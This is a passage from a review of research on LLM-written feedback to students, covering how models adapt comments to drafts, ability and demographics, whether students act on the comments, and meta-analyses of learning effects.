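Only the composition course had enough data to compare drafts, and one instructor taught both of its classes. That instructor significantly changed the share of five types of comment, both from first draft to revision and from revision to final draft. The best model, Mistral-24B, changed three. Gemini and Llama changed two, LearnLM one, and Qwen and Mistral-7B none. (The test results printed for LearnLM appear to match Llama's percentages, so the order of those two is doubtful.) The table shows the five types that the instructor changed:

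| Type of comment | Instructor: first draft | Revision | Final draft | Mistral-24B: first draft | Revision | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment requirements | 29% | 17% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Add more detail | 24% | 8% | 1% | 11% | 34% | 14% |
| Clarify something | 8% | 13% | 3% | 47% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistakes | 11% | 24% | 3% | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Praise | 27% | 38% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

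The instructor's comments follow a recognisable plan. They focus first on the assignment and the content, then more on mistakes, and at the end almost entirely on praise. Mistral-24B's comments changed at the revision stage and then changed back, so its comments on final drafts look much like those on first drafts. Both changes count as adaptation in the statistical test, although it is hard to see a teaching purpose in them. Even three out of five may therefore overstate how well the model adapts.

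The instructor's comments are also an imperfect standard. Under Hattie and Timperley's model, feedback on a final draft can still tell the student what to do in the next essay, but the instructor praised 85% of the paragraphs, which left little room for such advice.

### Adapting to stronger and weaker students

Almousa and colleagues also divided the composition essays at the median grade for each draft stage. These are the types of comment whose share differed significantly between the two groups:

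| Source | Type of comment | Stronger essays | Weaker essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Praise | 42% | 27% |
| Instructor | Assignment requirements | 18% | 30% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Clarify something | 7% | 12% |
| Mistral-24B | Clarify something | 38% | 47% |
| LearnLM | Mistakes | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-70B | Add more detail | 43% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | | |
| Mistral-7B | None | | |

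Most of the differences between the models' comments on weaker and stronger essays make sense, since weaker essays probably contain more mistakes and unclear passages. But the researchers ran about 30 tests on the models' comments, and one or two would come out significant by chance, so the four differences they found are weak evidence that these models adapt to students' ability.

In Munich, GPT-4's comments varied with the score. Students with full marks received much more praise and less feedback about concepts or self-regulation than students with no points. Verdicts and reasons were about equally common at every score.

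Giving conceptual explanations to students who made mistakes fits what Ryan and colleagues saw in their medical students, who seemed to benefit from explanations mainly after a wrong answer. GPT-4's feedback on self-regulation fits Hattie and Timperley's model less well. Hattie and Timperley expect students to be ready for this level as they become more fluent, so a student with full marks would be a good candidate for a question such as "How would you check this with new data?" GPT-4 more often only congratulated these students.

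The tone of LLM comments varies less with the quality of the work than the tone of a teacher's comments does. In the Spanish data, all three models praised very weak answers (0 to 2 points) less often than answers in general, but 47% to 57% of their comments on these answers still contained praise, compared with 23% of the instructors' comments. Zhao and colleagues also measured tone with a program that scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The instructors' average rose from −0.07 for the weakest answers to +0.45 for the best. The models' averages were between +0.17 and +0.26 for the weakest answers and changed little as grades rose.

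A gentle tone might spare a struggling student some embarrassment, but it can also hide how serious a problem is. A comment can make the problem clear without criticizing the student, as in "You have described a different method from the one in the question."

### A narrower range of requests

Essay comments from LLMs often tell students exactly what to change. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They coded what each comment asked the student to do ("revision work") and how it was phrased ("rhetorical strategy"), and a comment could have several codes.

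| Code | What the comment does | Teachers | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate (revision work) | Asks for a mechanical fix, such as a spelling | 48% | 73% |
| Elaborate (revision work) | Asks for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Correction (rhetorical strategy) | Supplies the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Command (rhetorical strategy) | Tells the student to do something | 47% | 73% |

The models asked fewer questions and less often asked students to interpret an idea, connect two parts of the essay or judge their own writing. To answer "Is this the right tone for your audience?", students have to make a judgment that they can make again in their next essay, whereas they may only need to copy a corrected spelling. In Hattie and Timperley's terms, the models' comments are probably more concentrated at the task level, although Tan and colleagues didn't code the levels. Claude Sonnet 5 coded the comments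 and agreed with human coders on 96% of a sample for revision work and 92% for rhetorical strategy.

The study also found that the models' comments resembled one another more than the teachers' did. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares each model with 61 teachers who have different habits. A student normally has one English teacher, whose comments may also be repetitive. The shares in the table are more informative because they compare the models with what teachers do on average.

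Asking the models for 20 varied comments at once changed the wording more than the teaching approach. Mechanical fixes and commands became only 8% to 9% less common. After two small models were trained on the teachers' comments, questions were more common in their output than in the training data (41.5% against 27%), but the models relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" About a quarter of their comments failed a basic check of accuracy and relevance, so a high count of questions does not mean that the questions suit the essay.

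### Adapting to who the student is

LLMs can also adapt their feedback to information that shouldn't matter. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) the same 600 essays by eighth-grade students. They added one sentence about the writer to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." The essays stayed the same, so any consistent change in the comments had to come from the added sentence.

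When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the comments contained more words about spelling, verbs and mistakes, and fewer about evidence and reasoning. Comments for students described as low-achieving used "should" and "spelling" more often, while those for students described as high-achieving used "potential" more often. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female, or as having a learning disability, tended to get more praise and less substantive criticism. For an essay about compulsory community service, GPT-3.5 suggested discussing how the service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders".

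Tan and colleagues measured the size of these shifts by listing the 20 words most typical of each description and calculating their share of the comments. Compared with a prompt that didn't describe the student, calling the student an English language learner raised the share of words on the matching list from 4.9% to 8.7%, and calling the student Black raised it from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the words from these same comments. The examples and the kinds of words on the lists are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompt contained only a name associated with a group, such as Lakisha or Juan.

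Two studies found that the writer's gender changed the comments, but it is less clear which gender gets the better ones. Du and Borchers (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, also used 600 essays, and either swapped gendered words within them or stated the writer's gender in the prompt. Stating the gender changed the comments only for the GPT and Llama models. Comments were more controlling for female writers and left male writers more choice. But in *Marked Pedagogies*, "consider" and "may" were more common in comments for girls and "try" in comments for boys, which suggests the reverse.

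Human teachers have similar biases, and Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers gave minority students too much praise and too little criticism. An LLM can repeat the same bias in every class that uses it. The safest remedy is to leave students' personal characteristics out of the prompt unless they have a clear use, though models may still infer some from the writing.

### Consistency or adaptation?

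Fairness seems to require that students with the same answer get the same help, whereas Hattie and Timperley want feedback to suit the learner. In Munich, GPT-4 did neither reliably. Besides giving uneven explanations to students who forgot the mode, it gave different comments to students who got the same question completely right. It told one only that the answer was correct, but also explained to another what measures of central tendency and spread are for. Herklotz and colleagues consider such differences less serious for correct answers than for incorrect ones, where a student may miss an explanation that a classmate with the same mistake received.

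When Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 of the Saudi exams again a week later, the total marks were very similar, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. But AlGhamdi didn't compare the wording or depth of the comments from the two rounds, so the result doesn't show whether the comments were consistent too.

When a model receives only the boxes students ticked, it has no information about why two students made the same mistake, so any difference between its comments is arbitrary. Consistency is then the better goal, even though identical comments aren't always ideal. For example, an instructor could require every comment on a wrong answer to explain the concept and let the rest vary.

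Adaptation makes more sense when the system has relevant evidence, such as the student's working, an earlier draft or a recurring mistake. Supplying this evidence may not be enough, since the models in the composition study were given the stage of each draft and mostly failed to use it as the instructor did. An explicit rule might work better, such as "on a final draft, comment only on what the student can use in the next essay". The instructor would then decide how comments should differ, and students could find out why theirs differed.

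## Whether students act on the comments

Even a correct comment that suits the student does nothing if the student skims it or decides it isn't worth the trouble. Researchers call acting on a comment "uptake". In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) studied 21 university course offerings in the first semester of 2025, in which students could ask an LLM to comment on study materials they had written. Students went straight from the comments to editing their work only 19% of the time.

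### What a comment costs the student

Mandouit and Hattie (2023) start from this problem in their revision of the 2007 model, *Revisiting "The Power of Feedback" from the perspective of the learner*. They argue that kinds of feedback differ in their effects on learning, motivation and emotions, and that these effects interact to determine how far students take feedback in and act on it. They also reword the model's questions from the student's perspective. Students want to know what they did well, where they can improve, how to improve, and what to do next time.

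Mandouit (2020) had arrived at the same four questions in a doctoral thesis that Hattie supervised, *Investigating how students receive, interpret, and respond to teacher feedback*. For the thesis, Mandouit showed sample comments at all four of Hattie and Timperley's levels to 103 students aged 15 to 18 at a school in regional Victoria, Australia, and later interviewed six of them.

The students found comments on process and self-regulation useful but discouraging, and many preferred a written comment on the task. Those interviewed were in their final years of school, when marks count toward university entrance. One, Tom, complained of "wasting time on open-ended questions" instead of hearing the right answer. Another, Li, found such comments too elaborate and would "just chuck them away".

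Mandouit explains these reactions as a weighing of costs, an idea that Hattie and Timperley had already mentioned. A student sets the likely benefit of a comment against the effort it demands, the risk of failing again and the damage to their self-image. The thesis combines this with the quality of the information:

| | Vague comment | Specific comment |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the student | The student is motivated but doesn't know what to do, and either ignores the comment or guesses what it means | The student is likely to act on it |
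| Discourages the student | The student is likely to ignore it | A confident student may act on it, while a less confident one may ignore it |

This is a plausible summary of what the students said, but nobody observed whether they would behave this way. They were judging comments on someone else's work, so they had nothing to revise.

The students in Mandouit's thesis agreed that praise alone taught them nothing, but they liked it next to a comment on the task because it encouraged them. Their preference doesn't show that praise helps, and in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, feedback with praise improved performance less on average than feedback without it. The students may still be right that a little encouragement makes them more willing to read on.

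Students also read information into comments that contained none. When the sample was only general praise, they still thought the teacher was telling the student something about grammar. The survey may have encouraged this by offering grammar as one of its fixed answers. But students also described in interviews how they filled the gaps in vague comments by drawing on their experience with earlier teachers or working out the meaning with friends.

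### The skill of using feedback

In 2018 David Carless and David Boud described "feedback literacy", the understanding, abilities and attitudes that students need to make good use of feedback. Its four parts are appreciating feedback, making judgements, managing emotions and taking action. If the bus-stop student reads that the 18 has pulled the mean up, the student has to see the comment as help and not just as a lost mark, judge whether it is true, get over the disappointment, and then try the calculation again. Judging whether the comment is true is harder with an LLM, because its wrong comments can be worded as confidently as its right ones.

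Low uptake of feedback is an old problem. In *Feedback literacy as a model to explore how learners respond to feedback*, Spooner and Pawlikowska (2023) note that students frequently ask for more feedback but often don't engage with it and may not even open it. Teachers may also expect too much. According to *Feedback for student learning in higher education*, some want students to take a more active part than the students are prepared to. An LLM can supply more comments, but that addresses only part of the problem.

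More recent research treats feedback literacy as something students develop through practice, not as a fixed trait. If that is right, the steps a system builds around a comment could matter as much as the comment's wording.

### Plain comments, optional help and a guided choice

Alsaiari and colleagues tested this on RiPPLE, a platform where students write practice questions, worked examples and notes for one another. In each of four rounds, students wrote one item, rated three of their classmates' items and practised with ten more. The study compared three workflows across 13,037 students, 51,296 items and 70 course offerings.

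In the first, students received a list of strengths and suggestions that they could read but not reply to. In the second, students saw no comments but could click an icon to chat with the LLM while they wrote. The third began with the same kind of list. The platform then prompted students to select the suggestions they thought worth pursuing, and opened a chat about those. Students could skip the selection, and did so for 37% of the items.

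| | Plain comments | Optional help | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semester | First, 2025 | Second, 2025 | First, 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Students | 3,723 | 3,951 | 5,363 |
| Items | 14,425 | 15,548 | 21,323 |
| What counted as uptake | Editing immediately after the comments | Asking for help and editing at some point afterwards | Editing at any point after the comments |
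| Observed uptake | 18.8% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| Estimated uptake | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Estimated revisions per item | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Estimated confidence (1–5) | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Estimated quality (0–5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

The estimated uptake is lower than the observed uptake because the estimate is for a typical student, while the observed figure is raised by a minority who revise often.

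The three uptake figures don't measure the same behaviour. With plain comments, students moved directly from the comments to a self-assessment page 79% of the time. If they went back to edit later, that would have counted as uptake under the guided workflow, but it didn't count with plain comments. If this happened in about one in eight of these cases, the gap of 10 percentage points would disappear. The number of revisions is a fairer comparison because it includes later edits, and it also favours the guided choice. So the guided workflow was probably associated with more revising, though the uptake figures may exaggerate the difference.

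The rate for optional help was only 0.1% because students rarely opened the chat. They asked for help with about 1% of the items, or roughly 155. Of these, 32 led to an edit, or about a fifth, which is close to the rate for plain comments. Edits that students made without the LLM didn't count, so this group may have revised its work as much as the others.

Students selected suggestions for 63% of the items but edited only 29%, so when they selected a suggestion, they left the item unchanged more than half of the time. Even an edit doesn't prove that the student followed a suggestion, since correcting a typo would count as an edit.

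Each workflow ran in a different semester, so the study can't separate the workflows' effects from other changes between semesters. Alsaiari and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini may have written better comments than GPT-4o mini, that the courses and students differed, and that students may have become more used to working with AI. Randomly assigning students in the same course to the three workflows, using the same model, would rule out these explanations.

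The differences in the quality of the items, as rated by classmates, are small. The guided group scored 0.14 points higher than the group with plain comments, but the optional-help group, nearly all of whom saw no AI comments, also scored 0.05 points higher than the plain-comments group. The cohorts probably differed in ability or in how generously they rated one another, since the comments are unlikely to have made the work worse. Such differences could also account for a good part of the guided group's 0.14-point lead. In addition, nearly a quarter of the guided group's items have no quality score, compared with 4% in each of the other groups. If those items were weaker than the rest, the guided group's average is too high.

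The guided group was also slightly more confident about its work than the group that had plain comments, by 0.07 points. The researchers point out that being more confident does not mean being more accurate. Testing whether the students judged their work better would require comparing each student's confidence with an independent rating.

### Comments that only ask students to reflect

Students made the fewest revisions when feedback only asked them to reflect, according to research summarised in AI in Education Knowledge Base's December newsletter, *AIEd Research Weekly Update #7* (2026). The newsletter gives this result in one line, so the evidence is weak, but it fits what Mandouit's students said. A question such as "How could you check your choice against the data?" leaves the student to find the mistake, think of a remedy and carry it out, and a student who can't find the mistake won't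 know what to revise.

This complicates scoring schemes that treat self-regulation as one of the most valuable levels. Qian and colleagues' score gives self-regulation twice as much weight as the task, so it could favour the comments that students are least likely to act on. But a count of revisions is a poor test of this level, because a student might answer the question, conclude that the draft is fine and check the next one more carefully, all without making a revision.

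Reflection may work better as a separate step than as the whole comment. In *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, Ates (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,176 first-year science students wrote and revised three short scientific arguments. The experiment randomly assigned 48 course sections to different kinds of feedback. One group received GPT-5's comments directly, while another received them after judging their own drafts against the marking criteria.

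Ates measured uptake with an index that combined students' explanations of their revisions, how well the revisions matched the feedback, the share of substantial revisions traceable to feedback, and reading time. Students who judged their own work before receiving the comments scored 0.24, compared with −0.02 for those who received the comments directly. A third group also received classmates' comments and wrote a memo on which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected. This group scored 0.31, which was not significantly higher than 0.24, so a brief self-assessment may have provided most of the benefit.

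The index favors the self-assessment groups, though. A revision also counted as matching the feedback if it addressed an issue from the student's own self-assessment, so these students had more issues their revisions could match. Such a revision may show good self-regulation, but the student isn't acting on the LLM's comment.

### Comments that a teacher has edited

Uptake looks far higher in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, a study by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) of a writing platform used in 120 schools. An LLM suggested improvements to a pupil's short essay. A teacher then kept, changed or replaced the suggestions before the pupil wrote a second version. The data cover 57,954 essays by 10,195 pupils between May 2023 and July 2025. Pupils adopted 84.7% of the LLM suggestions that the teacher left largely unchanged, and 91.9% of those that the teacher had substantially rewritten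 or added.

These rates can't be compared with RiPPLE's 26% because the data include only pupils who submitted a second version, which leaves out any who ignored every suggestion and stopped there. The rates also depend on a program that compared the meaning of each suggestion with the sentences the pupil had changed to determine whether the pupil had adopted it. If the suggestion was to describe a park more vividly, a dull new sentence about the park might still have counted.

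Wang and colleagues call the teachers' higher rate a "trust premium", but trust is an unlikely explanation because the pupils couldn't see directly who had written a suggestion. The teachers' suggestions may have been better or easier to follow.

Most of them also seem to have been about different essays. Teachers made an average of about 0.1 changes per essay when they started from the LLM's suggestions, but wrote about four suggestions when they started from scratch. The comparison is therefore largely between essays on which teachers wrote their own feedback and essays on which they passed on the LLM's. Teachers who take the time to write their own suggestions may also do more to get pupils to use them.

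The teachers' grades rose from 75.2 to 80.3 out of 100 between the two versions. No group revised without suggestions, so a second attempt alone might have produced some of the gain.

### Comments on how a student wrote

Students might also find a comment more worthwhile if it took account of how they had worked. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, Zafar and Yousaf (2026) asked undergraduates who were not native English speakers to write an essay in 20 minutes. Gemini received the finished essay, copies saved every three minutes and a record of deletions. It could then point out, for example, that a long pause and heavy rewriting near the end suggested trouble with the conclusion.

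Of the 43 students who completed the survey, 95% agreed that the feedback identified where they had revised or hesitated, but only 74% agreed that it matched their thinking. Five students reported that the model had detected a revision but misjudged the reason for it, treating a small correction, such as a typing error, as a deeper change. Students who thought the feedback matched their thinking tended to find it more useful, though the correlation was modest (0.33).

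The students didn't revise their essays, and no comparison group received ordinary comments, so the study can't show whether information about the writing process makes students more likely to act on comments. Nearly half of the students (20) asked for more practical guidance. A description of a pause is about the process, but it doesn't give the student a strategy for the next essay.

### Does it matter that an LLM wrote the comment?

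Students tend to trust teachers' comments more than an LLM's. Alsaiari and colleagues cite work by Tanya Nazaretsky and others that found a clear preference for teachers' comments. They also warn that some students dismiss useful advice from an LLM because they distrust the source, while others accept its suggestions without judging them.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) cites one study in which students considered AI feedback highly reliable and another in which they checked its suggestions online. Students often like the speed of AI tools but doubt that the advice is accurate or fits their work, according to *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026).

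Students may act on a comment that they don't entirely trust. A result reported in AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #3* (2026) suggests this, as AI feedback did as much for revisions as teachers' feedback but less for motivation. If this holds more widely, the source of a comment may affect how students feel about the work more than what they change. But teachers and LLMs also write different comments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source. A cleaner test would give all students the same comments, tell half that a lecturer wrote them and half that an LLM did, and compare their revisions.

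More trust would not always help. In Munich, 11% of GPT-4's comments on wrong answers contained an error, and a student who acted on every comment would have acted on those too. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examines a possible safeguard, making students write down why they accept or reject each suggestion. This slows them down and gives them a reason to compare the advice with what they wanted to say. It also makes each comment more work to use, which on Mandouit's account could lead some students to ignore it.

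### More revision is not the same as more learning

The bus-stop student could act on "the median, 3, fits better" in a few seconds by crossing out the 6 and writing 3. A researcher would record full uptake, although the student might choose the mean again the next day. Another student might understand how the 18 affects the mean but have no reason to correct a finished practice exam. The researcher would record that this student ignored the comment.

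Ates's experiment suggests that this difference matters. Students who received GPT-5's comments directly improved their drafts more than students who received only classmates' comments (by 3.4 points compared with 2.8, on a scale from 4 to 16). But they scored no higher on the uptake index and did no better on a later task without AI. The group that judged its own work first did better on both measures. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* cites a similar case from a writing class, where GPT's feedback improved students' revisions but not their next piece of writing.

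Uptake may still be part of how comments lead to learning. In a statistical analysis, uptake alone accounted for about a fifth of the self-assessment group's advantage over direct comments on the later task (0.21 of 1.15 points). The disadvantage of direct comments also seemed greatest among students with low feedback literacy, though Ates treats this result as exploratory. The students who judged their own drafts got extra practice applying the marking criteria, and some of their advantage may come from that rather than from making better use of GPT-5's comments.

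## Whether students learn more

Studies of AI feedback measure three outcomes: better revisions, better work on new tasks while students still receive comments, and transfer to new tasks after the comments stop. Results can differ across these outcomes, as they did in Ates's experiment. Transfer is the best evidence of learning.

Some researchers measure improvement in a piece of work separately from learning. Yan had 117 Chinese students of English work with ChatGPT's comments for seven weeks, either alone or with a teacher, classmates or both. Yan defined "improvement" as the gain from draft to final version, and "learning" as the score on a similar new task afterwards. Other studies make the distinction less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming courses, and in some of its studies students could use generative AI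 during the exam, so a high score may only mean that a student had practised with the tool.

### Better drafts

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 459 tenth-grade pupils learning English wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it. One group received comments from GPT-3.5, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. A program trained on expert-rated essays scored the texts. Revisions by the group with comments scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, so the average pupil in that group did better than about 58% of those without comments.

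The comments had a larger effect on how pupils felt, raising motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34). Chen and colleagues also report a difference in perceived usefulness (1.19).

A trial in Hong Kong had a similar design. Chan, Lo and Wong (2024), in *Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI*, gave first-year students half an hour to write about whether children under five should be allowed to use tablets and smartphones. The students then had 25 minutes to reread and revise. One group received up to 500 words of comments from GPT-3.5, and the other received nothing. Instructors marked both versions:

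| | First version | Revised version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-3.5's comments | 56.4 | 64.0 | 7.6 |
| Without comments | 56.7 | 61.2 | 4.5 |

Students who received comments gained 7.6 marks on their second attempt, and students who received none gained 4.5, so a second attempt alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

Chan and colleagues report 918 participants, but their statistical tests fit a sample of 194. The averages also become whole numbers when multiplied by 97, which suggests 97 students in each group. It matters how these 194 students came to be analysed, because random assignment protects a comparison only if the students analysed are a fair sample of those assigned. Students' answers about their motivation also correlated with their gain in marks at 0.88, which is extraordinarily high for a short questionnaire.

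Chan and colleagues also point out that the comments may have helped by giving students a reason to revise. The essay didn't count toward a qualification, and students told to improve it without being told how might not see why they should. If so, the content of the comments may have mattered little. Giving the other group a page of general advice on essay writing would have tested this.

### After the comments stop

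Meyer and colleagues' pupils later wrote a second essay on a different topic, without comments. Two trials described by Chen and colleagues, both in programming courses at European universities, also tested what students retained after the help ended. In these trials, LLMs explained compiler errors, the often cryptic messages that appear when a computer can't translate code into a program it can run. The comparison groups saw only the standard messages.

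Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) gave 248 students a test at the start and another two months later, and switched off GPT-4o's explanations for the second test. Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 with 257 beginners on 141 tasks. They made its explanations available for only the first half of the tasks in each module of the course.

| Trial | While students had the comments | On new work without them |
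|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues (GPT-3.5) | Better revisions (0.19) | No significant difference (0.13) |
| Pankiewicz and Baker (GPT-4o) | More focus, less confusion and frustration, by students' own account | No significant difference in scores, but students finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
| Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4) | Slightly higher scores, and fewer tasks that ran over time | Almost no differences |
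| Ates (GPT-5) | Drafts improved more than with classmates' comments | No better than with classmates' comments |

The right-hand column is discouraging, but students may have learned something even where the result is "no significant difference". In Meyer and colleagues' trial, the effect on the new essay was 0.13, not much less than the 0.19 on the revision. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.13 about a quarter of the time, and the result is consistent with anything from a slight loss (around −0.1) to a gain of about 0.35. A trial with two equal groups would need nearly 1,900 students, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.13.

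Pankiewicz and Baker's students finished the second test about 18% faster and fixed errors more quickly, which is useful to a programmer. They may have become better at reading the compiler's messages without becoming better at working out what a program should do, in which case a test score would not show the gain.

Zhou and colleagues' trial is the clearest example of help that works only while students have it, because the same students switched between working with and without it. But the benefits were small, and apart from the drop in tasks that ran over time, most only just reached statistical significance or fell slightly short of it. If a third of such a small benefit had carried over, the trial would probably not have detected it. The later tasks in a module may also have produced different errors from the ones GPT-4 had explained.

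A smaller study found more positive results. *How Self-Regulated Learning Is Affected by Feedback Based on Large Language Models* (2025) followed 63 computer science students in northern China through a ten-week Python course. About half had only the platform's automatic test results. The others also had GPT-3.5, which pointed out errors, explained concepts and gave hints, and they could ask it questions at any time. That group regulated its own learning better and performed better academically. With about 30 students in each group, a few unusually strong students could change the result. Because the GPT-3.5 group had both comments and conversation, the study also can't show which of them helped.

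### Tailored comments or a ready-made one

In most of these trials, the comparison group received little or no feedback. Kinder and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a harder test, in a trial that Chen and colleagues also describe. They had 269 trainee teachers in Germany read about a fictional teacher's judgment of a student and write a paragraph on whether they agreed and why. One group received GPT-4's comments on their own paragraphs. Everyone in the other group received the same expert-written text, which gave the correct decision and explained several ways to justify it.

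All the trainees then wrote about a new case. Those who had received GPT-4's comments justified their decisions slightly better, according to two raters who didn't know which feedback each trainee had received. These trainees were no more likely to make the right decision. The type of feedback explained less than 2% of the variation in the quality of the justifications, which would correspond to an effect size of about 0.26 for two groups of equal size.

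This is one of the few signs of transfer in a randomised trial of LLM comments, and the comparison was with good feedback. However, the GPT-4 group also wrote much longer answers on the new case (roughly 0.8 on the same scale). Raters can find more to credit in a longer answer, so length may explain some of the gain in quality. Writing more can also be a real improvement if the extra sentences contain reasons.

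The small difference matters for large courses, where instructors can do something other than use an LLM or give no comment at all. An instructor who has already written a model solution could give every student who gets the question wrong the same good explanation, with almost no extra work and no risk of 34 students getting comments about the wrong table. An LLM's comments are worth their errors only if students learn enough more from them than from that explanation. Tailored comments probably help more when students make many different mistakes, as in essays, than when most of them forget the mode.

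### Judging one's own work

Students have to get better at judging their own work if feedback is to make them less dependent on it. Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested for this improvement in 459 pupils, apparently the same ones as in Meyer and colleagues' trial, since the number, task and language model match. The pupils rated their own essays after the first draft and again after revising, and the researchers compared these ratings with their actual performance.

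On average, GPT-3.5's comments made no significant difference to the accuracy of the pupils' ratings. Pupils whose first rating was far off became more accurate with comments than similar pupils did without them, but pupils who had rated their first draft accurately became less accurate.

The benefit for poor judges is fairly convincing, because they were compared with pupils who started out equally far off. Liebenow and colleagues describe the loss among good judges as exploratory, and part of it could be a statistical artefact. Some pupils rate their first draft accurately by luck, so the group that looks best at first tends to look worse the second time. If the loss is real, these pupils may have trusted the comment over their own correct judgment. That would be a good reason to ask students to judge their draft before they see any comments, as Ates did.

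### Why the averages disagree

Meta-analyses of AI's effect on learning give estimates that differ by a factor of six. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* pools 52 studies of teaching with generative AI and finds an effect size of 1.19. By that figure, the average student with AI would do better than about 88% of those without it. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* uses 1,840 effects from the individual studies in 67 meta-analyses and finds an effect size of 0.20.

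Part of the disagreement comes from what AI feedback is compared with. The most relevant comparison for a teacher is with human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an average difference in performance of 0.25 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. Students rated the AI's feedback slightly lower (−0.20). Neither difference was statistically significant.

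The interval leaves room for AI feedback to be slightly worse than human feedback or a good deal better, so it doesn't establish Kaliisa and colleagues' conclusion that the two are potentially equally effective. Results also varied enormously across the studies of language and writing (an I² of 95%). The human feedback came from classmates as well as teachers, and the research on AI feedback they draw on includes older writing software such as Grammarly as well as LLMs. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether a current LLM can replace a particular lecturer's comments.

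Mathematics has the most up-to-date collection. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, run a "living" meta-analysis, which they update every two months. The November 2026 version contains 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect on maths performance is 0.52, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.32 and 0.72. It depends heavily on the role of the teacher:

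| Who taught the two groups | Studies | Average effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher in both, with AI added in one | 27 | 0.68 |
| No teacher in either, with AI in one | 8 | 0.21 |
| A teacher in one, AI in the other | 4 | 0.09 |

The 0.09 estimate comes from only four studies, and the true effect could easily be a moderate loss or gain. Still, the overall 0.52 is weak evidence that AI can replace a teacher, because it comes mostly from classes that had a teacher throughout.

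Strohmaier and colleagues also sort the studies by the AI's purpose, which shows that little of the evidence concerns comments. In 25 of the 37 studies, students held a conversation with the AI. Feedback without a conversation is grouped with ready-made answers, explanations and checks. The five studies in that group have an average of 0.37, with an interval that just includes zero.

Strohmaier and colleagues find only weak evidence that the age of the model matters, although studies with 2025 models average 0.74, compared with 0.52 for those with 2023 models.

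#### The test and the design

The timing of the test can change the result as much as the comparison group. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis of computer feedback by Azevedo and Bernard, long before LLMs, which found an average effect of 0.80 on immediate tests and 0.35 on delayed ones. Only three of the 37 maths studies included a delayed test. The average effect in those three was slightly higher than on the immediate tests, but three studies are too few to show that gains from LLMs last.

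Less rigorous studies also tend to report larger effects. The 12 maths studies that randomly assigned individual students average 0.35, well below the overall 0.52, although Strohmaier and colleagues can't rule out that this difference is due to chance. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that many studies don't clearly define what the students with ChatGPT did or what the other group did instead. If one class has ChatGPT and two extra hours of practice, and the other has neither, the extra practice may explain the whole difference in results.

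#### Missing studies

Publication bias raises the average effect in the literature because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect of a tool is 0.2, and five equally large studies estimate it at −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is 0.2, the true effect, but if journals publish only the last two, the published average is 0.5.

Statisticians can estimate this distortion from patterns in the published results, such as a shortage of small studies that found nothing. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* reports strong evidence of severe bias, and correcting for it reduces the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.20. The corrected average could be anywhere from zero to 0.32. The effects also vary so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. The collected studies cover all kinds of AI in education,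 but the results from before and after 2023 are similar.

Errors in the meta-analyses add to the problem. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a widely cited 2025 paper by Wang and Fan that reported large benefits of ChatGPT. Six days later, other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias in the same data. The reanalysis got a fraction of the attention, and the journal took almost a year to retract the original because of discrepancies in the analysis. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite an audit by O'Neill of 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education, which found serious problems in every one. In *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, Sawchuk (2026) reports on a review that calls the recent favourable meta-analyses fatally flawed.

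The collection of maths studies shows no sign of publication bias. That may be because Strohmaier and colleagues screen studies more strictly. They question authors whose data look implausible or whose references don't exist, and exclude the study if nobody replies. Or 37 very different studies may be too few to reveal a bias.

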